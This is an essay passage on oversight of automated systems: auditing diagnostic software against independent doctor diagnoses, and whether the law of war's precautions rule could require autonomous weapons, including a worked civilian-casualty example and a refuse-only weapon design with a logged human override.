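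A hospital could have doctors diagnose a random 5% of patients before they see the software's answer, then check both diagnoses against how the patients' illnesses developed. The patients would still benefit from the software, the doctors would keep practising, and the hospital would have an independent measure of how accurate each is. A few doctors would need to do most of this work, since one case a week is too few to keep a doctor skilled. Requiring a doctor to approve every diagnosis instead would be a poor solution, because supervisors can make a good machine's results worse.

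### A duty to use autonomous weapons

The law of war may also favour machines. The 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to take "all feasible precautions" in choosing their weapons and methods, to minimise harm to civilians. Michael Schmitt and other lawyers who oppose a ban on autonomous weapons have pointed out that this rule requires commanders to compare weapons by their effects. If a commander has two suitable weapons, and the autonomous one would achieve the same result with fewer civilian deaths, the rule seems to require the commander to use it.

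This reading of the rule is plausible, but the duty would be narrow. It would cover only weapons the commander has and can practically use, and most lawyers don't think it obliges a country to buy better ones. The commander would also need to know that the autonomous weapon was safer in those conditions, and nobody has published error rates that could show this.

The rule also judges one attack at a time, while a good weapon can change how many attacks an army makes. Suppose an army makes 100 attacks that each kill 0.2 civilians on average, then switches to a weapon that kills half as many per attack but makes 300 attacks possible:

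before: 100 × 0.2 = 20 deaths

after: 300 × 0.1 = 30 deaths

Each attack satisfies the duty better than before, but 50% more civilians die in total because there are more attacks. The extra attacks might shorten the war and save lives overall, but a commander choosing a weapon for one attack can't know that.

Even if machines become better at recognising civilians, letting them refuse attacks rather than start them could satisfy the duty. A person would choose the target, and the weapon would hold its fire if it detected a school or a surrendering soldier. Arkin's ethical governor could work this way. A wrongful refusal usually does less harm than a wrongful attack, and the dignity argument doesn't apply to a machine that can only refuse, because it doesn't choose anyone's death.

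Enemies would try to exploit such a veto, perhaps by painting hospital symbols on ammunition stores, and a refusal at the wrong moment could kill the soldiers relying on the weapon. Those soldiers would need a way to overrule the veto. The F-16's paddle switch is a reasonable model, because it works at once but takes a deliberate act. An army could also record each time a soldier used the override and what the machine had detected.
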